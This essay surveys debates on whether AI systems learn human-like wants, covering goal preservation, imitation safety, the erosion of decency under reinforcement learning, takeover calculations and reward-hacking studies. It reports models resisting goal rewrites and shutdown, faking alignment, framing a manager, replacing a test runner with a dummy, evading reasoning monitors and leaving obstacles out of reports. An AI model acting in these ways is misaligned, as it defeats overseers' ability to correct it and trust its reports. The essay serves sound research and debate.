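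The explanation fits some familiar cases. Byrnes mentions radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. In a group that admires loyalty to a cause, approval should make people guard their goals, and it seems to. But a father would surely refuse a pill that would end his love for his daughter, even if he were guaranteed the admiration of everyone he knew for taking it, because he wants her to be all right. Byrnes could reply that the father imagines what his friends would think of him today. That may be true, but if we can always explain a choice by an imagined audience that would approve of it, the explanation becomes hard to test. Byrnes does say that approval is the main source of such preferences, not the only one.

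Another possible explanation comes from De Font Reaulx, who treats rewards as evidence about what is valuable rather than as the thing a person is after. On this view, a man who learns to like olives has found out that he was wrong about them, and he has no more reason to resist this change than any other correction. Byrnes also mentions the cynical view that people make the best of changes they can't prevent.

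An experiment could compare these explanations by asking people whether they would take a pill that made them love opera. The researchers would vary whether the participants' friends admire opera lovers, whether experts say opera is worth loving, and whether opera would take time from something the participants already care about. If Byrnes is right, the friends' admiration should matter most, even when participants could take the pill in secret. If people treat new wants as discoveries, the experts' opinion should matter more. If they protect their goals as planners do, they should refuse mainly when opera would take time from what they already care about.

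### Two robots and some tokens

Suppose there are two versions of the robot that collects tokens for charge. The charge robot plans directly from its fixed reward, so it always chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most charge. The token robot was trained on the same reward but came to want tokens for their own sake, and it plans how to get them. Its learning has been turned off since training. Either robot can collect 50 tokens in a shift. Fetching each token uses 1 unit of charge and brings 3, so either robot gains 100 units per shift.

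Then the tokens stop bringing charge. Once the charge robot has this information, it predicts that a shift of collecting would use up 50 units of charge, so it stops. The token robot keeps collecting. If it has 40 units left, it can collect 40 tokens before it runs flat, unless it finds power elsewhere. If its learning were switched on, these losses would probably weaken its want for tokens, since the reward still depends on charge.

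Next, someone installs a wall socket that supplies 200 units of charge per shift. The charge robot stays plugged in all day. If its reward depended on its charge sensor, and a loose wire made that sensor read 500 units, it would prefer the wire to the socket. The token robot plugs in for a fifth of the shift, gains 40 units, and uses them to collect 40 tokens in the remaining time. Tokens were a way to get charge during training, but this robot now charges itself so that it can collect tokens.

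If the token robot's learning were on, the reward from charging at the socket could also gradually turn it into a robot that wants to sit at sockets. If it understood this, it might keep its visits short or look for a way to switch off its learning. Byrnes similarly avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who wants them.

Finally, an engineer offers to rewrite both robots so that they want to empty bins. The charge robot expects a bin-emptying robot would get 120 units per shift, fewer than the 200 it gets now, so it refuses. If the engineer adds a faster charger that would supply 300, it accepts, even though it will no longer care about charge. The token robot refuses because it expects its future self to ignore tokens. It would accept if it believed the engineer would put 60 tokens in its box every shift. Both robots judge the new goal entirely by their present one.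 A robot that found the engineer's good opinion rewarding might agree just because she would think better of it.

Suppose one robot is hard-wired to seek charge and another has learned to want tokens. If an engineer changes the line of code that rewards charge so that it rewards emptying bins, the first robot will start emptying bins the next time it makes a plan. The second will keep collecting tokens because it doesn't use that line. To change what it wants, she would have to switch its learning back on and retrain it, or find and change the parameters that encode the want.

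## Would human-like wants make AI safer?

Since developers can't simply rewrite a learned want, it matters a lot which wants a system learns. Most people don't want to hurt their neighbours, even when they would gain by it. A system that learned people's wants might therefore be safer than one that learned to want tokens, or whatever else its training rewarded. Researchers disagree about whether it would be safer, and about whether the most capable future systems would have human-like wants.

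### A faithful imitator

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a highly advanced system whose only training is to imitate people. Their argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction.
2. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human.
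3. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
4. So it will probably not cause human extinction.

Perhaps the hardest objection they discuss is adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. To predict what people do, a network might develop an internal planner with its own goals. If the planner understood that training would change it whenever it predicted badly, it could predict well until developers put the system to use, and only then pursue its goals.

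Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a planner would understand its situation. During training, its choices have no visible effect outside the computation it belongs to, so it has no evidence that they could affect the wider world. They also doubt that it could survive training. It only approves the imitation that another part of the network produces, a task that requires no planning, so further training would tend to repurpose its parameters for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter grant that this depends on the network's design, and they don't claim the argument is conclusive.

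Their appeal to history seems weaker. Nobody has gained total control over humanity, but that may be only because nobody was able to, since many rulers took as much as they could. A system that ran as thousands of fast copies would have opportunities that no person has had, and a faithful imitation of an ambitious person might use them. The claim that few people would accept extinction is stronger, but it doesn't rule out great harm short of extinction. The argument also covers only systems that purely imitate people. Cohen and Hutter think that agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term are dangerous, and most current assistants have had some training of that kind.

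### Decency that wears away

Steven Byrnes thinks this further training matters a great deal. The argument he gives in *Foom & Doom 2* runs roughly as follows:

1. When people write kindly, they are usually not hiding a ruthless plan, so a model that copies their behaviour mostly stays kind when circumstances change.
2. Training on task success favours whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating.
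3. As this training grows, copied behaviour has less influence on what the system does.
4. So language models are mostly decent now but will become less so, and an agent built on reinforcement learning alone would have no copied decency to begin with.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after pretraining 60 per cent of a model's behaviour is lastingly kind, 2 per cent is kind only until betrayal is useful, and the rest is grumpy or incoherent. Training on people's ratings removes the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but raters can't tell the two sorts of kindness apart, so the ratio between them stays at 30 to 1. Developers then train the model on programming tasks, where the temporarily kind behaviour can turn ruthless. If ruthlessness passes the tests twice as often, and each round of training reinforces behaviour in proportion to its success, the ratio halves every round. After five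 rounds, ruthless behaviour is slightly more common than lasting kindness.

If ruthlessness did not increase success, the ratio would not change. Byrnes accepts that developers can reduce the damage by correcting faulty tests, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it, because secretly acquiring resources would still help with almost any task.

One reader of Byrnes's later post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) suggested that a model might keep human-like goals while reinforcement learning made it better at achieving them. After all, people plan and compete, and most aren't ruthless. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.)

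Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent new sciences, as people have, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the choice would have to depend on how well the ideas work, or errors would pile up. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from people would matter less and less.

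The reader answered that people in the box would also select ideas by results, but with their social instincts intact, so a good enough imitation of people should do the same. Byrnes doesn't think language models can imitate how people learn. They can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning process, at least not in a way that would carry over to a new subject.

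### Knowing what kindness is

Yudkowsky and Soares expect less from human data than Byrnes does, even at the start. *If AIs are trained on human data*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an argument of this form:

1. Training on human text makes concepts such as love and kindness more prominent in an AI's thinking.
2. What the AI steers towards depends on a complex tangle of internal forces, and knowing a concept does not make it care about that concept in the way people do.
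3. Only a narrow range of ways of caring would lead to a good outcome once the AI became superintelligent.
4. So human data makes a good outcome more likely, but still very unlikely.

They compare this to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the collected works of Shakespeare. The monkeys are vastly more likely to produce the single act, but they still have almost no chance of doing so.

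In an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that pessimists give too little weight to how early AI models learn human concepts. Natural selection couldn't make genetic fitness a motive for our ancestors because they had no concept of it, but a language model has a concept of honesty before post-training begins. Simple training on ratings has also produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations. Carlsmith complains that pessimists often count a chatbot's strange threats as evidence for their view but don't count the many chatbots that make no threats as evidence against it.

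Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they are not worried about ordinary new situations. They expect an AI's drives to settle differently once it is far more intelligent and its surroundings no longer resemble its training. Carlsmith himself finds it plausible that current models have quite alien motives, partly because of eerie passages in the reasoning of some OpenAI models. Both sides could therefore agree about how AI behaves today and still disagree about how a superintelligence would behave.

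### Does safety need human motives?

Carlsmith's main disagreement with them is about how good an AI's motives have to be. His argument goes like this:

1. An AI's values have to be almost exactly right only if it will shape the future without accepting correction.
2. Developers can aim instead for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power.
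3. Such a refusal has to hold only in the dangerous situations that the AI actually meets.
4. So safe motives need not be very human-like.

He compares such an AI to a program that classifies images. People can fool these programs with altered pictures that wouldn't fool a human, but the programs can still be reliable enough to use.

Carlsmith also disputes how easily ambition would lead to a takeover. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 10, failure at −5 and the necessary deceit at −3, and has a 20 per cent chance of success. An attempt is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 3 = −5, so the AI won't try. If success were certain and required nothing it disliked, even an AI that valued control at 0.1 would go ahead. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI could take over with almost no risk and without doing much it dislikes, which may not be true of AIs only somewhat more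 capable than current ones.

But many useful jobs require an AI to pursue a distant result. An AI that has to make money over several years but refuses to lie may look for ways to mislead customers with true statements. If developers forbid that, it may find another loophole. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and proposes that developers limit what the AI can do as well as what it is willing to do, so that there are fewer loopholes for its refusals to cover. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the refusals of a smarter-than-human AI with alien motives.

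### What else people want

Human-like wants could also make an AI dangerous. People learn greed and rivalry from one another, as Girard stressed, and some learn to enjoy dominating others. A system that imitated people faithfully would be likely to acquire these wants too. Even ordinary, decent wants could cause trouble. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so an AI that shared this attitude might resist shutdown and retraining.

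Copying a model could also make a common vice more harmful. A greedy merchant has one lifetime and has to deal with other people, many of whom want different things. Copies of a greedy model would probably share its greed and might find it easier to cooperate in satisfying it. A want for rank would cause a different problem because, unlike wealth, first place can't be shared.

The wants a model takes on from these depend partly on the text it is trained on. Tice and colleagues got models to make better choices by adding stories about well-behaved AIs to that text. They also depend on which character post-training selects, though other characters may remain available. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions.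 But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

Further training on good examples may not remove such a character. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had learned to write insecure code and trained them on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models then seemed fine on the usual tests, but still misbehaved when a prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

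Power might act as a cue in the same way. An assistant's manners may come mostly from text about helpful people in junior positions. If the assistant starts to run a company, the closest examples in its training text may be executives, some of them ruthless. Researchers could test this by giving a model a chance to cheat a supplier and varying only whether it acts as a clerk or as the owner. Training will also strengthen greed, wherever it came from, if greedy behavior scores higher.

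### Does learning to cheat make a model worse?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example when a program makes its tests pass without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether reward hacking leads to other bad behaviour, as narrow fine-tuning on misconduct can. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in invented documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where cheating worked, and tested it on unrelated matters.

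Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic found strong misalignment on all its tests. The model sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and faked agreement with its trainers' aims. Three remedies worked: preventing cheating, varied safety training on ratings, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable.

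Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, a model with publicly available parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. In one later test, the model acted as a trading assistant at a firm that would expand the AI's role if one more human manager broke the rules. The model had the chance to frame a manager. On a combined measure of misalignment, the five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

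This result complicates Byrnes's account. If models became ruthless only because ruthlessness earned more reward, telling them that cheating was acceptable should have made little difference, since cheating still earned the reward. If human writing associates cheating with bad characters, the persona view explains the result better, and part of the erosion comes from imitation.

The association is hard to remove in advance. Jose and Stastny trained other copies on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. These copies described cheating favorably, even when challenged. After they learned to cheat, however, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than copies that were not trained on the documents. A model's statements about cheating are evidently a poor guide to how cheating will change it.

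Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have produced less clear results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four models with publicly available parameters. Cheating was common, but wider misalignment varied a good deal between models and tests. The smallest model framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time in one run and 39 per cent in another. A larger model from the same family did so 25 and 15 per cent of the time in its two runs. Jose and Stastny note that the team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

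Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misalignment in models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on many kinds of programming task without telling them how to cheat, but both learned to do it. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and once replaced the program that ran the tests' commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models still scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, about the same as before training. The result was no different when a model was told during training that cheating was evil and found out that cheating was rewarded.

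Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a cheater's character, perhaps because no documents had presented reward hacking as a single trait. They also say they may not have trained their models long enough. But Jose and Stastny produced wider misalignment without documents presenting it that way, although their prompts did describe the tricks. For now, the evidence strongly supports Byrnes's claim that training on faulty tests teaches cheating, but gives much less support to the claim that cheating makes a model less decent in general.

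Inoculation prompting also has limits. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly all the time with a hint in the prompt, and almost never after the researchers removed it. But after Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models with inoculation prompts, similar prompts, even ones with the opposite meaning, brought out misaligned behaviour. This happened less when the models learned from their own outputs, which is closer to how developers use the method.

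### What newer models do

Some newer models cheat less than older ones, which suggests that erosion is not inevitable as training on task success grows. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of part of the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models cheated on programming problems with no honest solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of them, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6.

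Independent tests show that cheating rates differ widely between developers' models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, put several models through 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the cheating rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself. Presumably all these developers train on task success, so their other choices must matter a lot.

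Low rates of cheating don't prove that a model has kept human-like motives, because it might have learned to recognise tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

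A model can also behave better than earlier ones and be more dangerous. The companion summary *Section 4a* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times the damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic put the risk from Opus 4.8, a later model, at "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

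None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on task success, because developers change many things between one model and the next. Højmark and colleagues come closer by comparing stages within a single training run. They found that reward-seeking grew, which fits Byrnes's claim, at least when no safety training counteracts the effect.

### What researchers can test now

Researchers could test part of the disagreement between Byrnes and his reader. They could take one pretrained model and train copies of it to succeed at tasks, some for longer than others. Half the copies would train on tests that reward cheating, and half on tests that are as sound as the researchers can make them. Each copy would then get a chance to profit by betraying someone, in a setting it had no reason to think was a test. If Byrnes is right that selection for success is itself the problem, the copies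 trained on sound tests should also become more ruthless, though more slowly. If only the copies trained on faulty tests do, careful developers could avoid much of the erosion.

Researchers can also look inside a model trained only to imitate and check for the kind of hidden planner that Cohen and Hutter think unlikely. They can test whether a model's concept of honesty affects its choices in unfamiliar situations, as Carlsmith would expect, and whether its refusals hold as they give it more ways around them. Good results would be some evidence of safety, but Yudkowsky and Soares would say we can learn little from them about a far more intelligent system. Nobody can test such a system yet, so their disagreement with Carlsmith is largely about how much will change as AI becomes more capable.

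Byrnes's claim about agents built on reinforcement learning alone is also a forecast, since the brain-like systems he has in mind don't exist. He supports it with theory and with the record of simpler programs, such as one that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Superintelligence might come from such agents, from language models with much more training on task success, or from something closer to pure imitation, depending on inventions nobody has made. Someone who expects imitation to produce superintelligence can accept everything Byrnes says about reinforcement learning and still be fairly hopeful.
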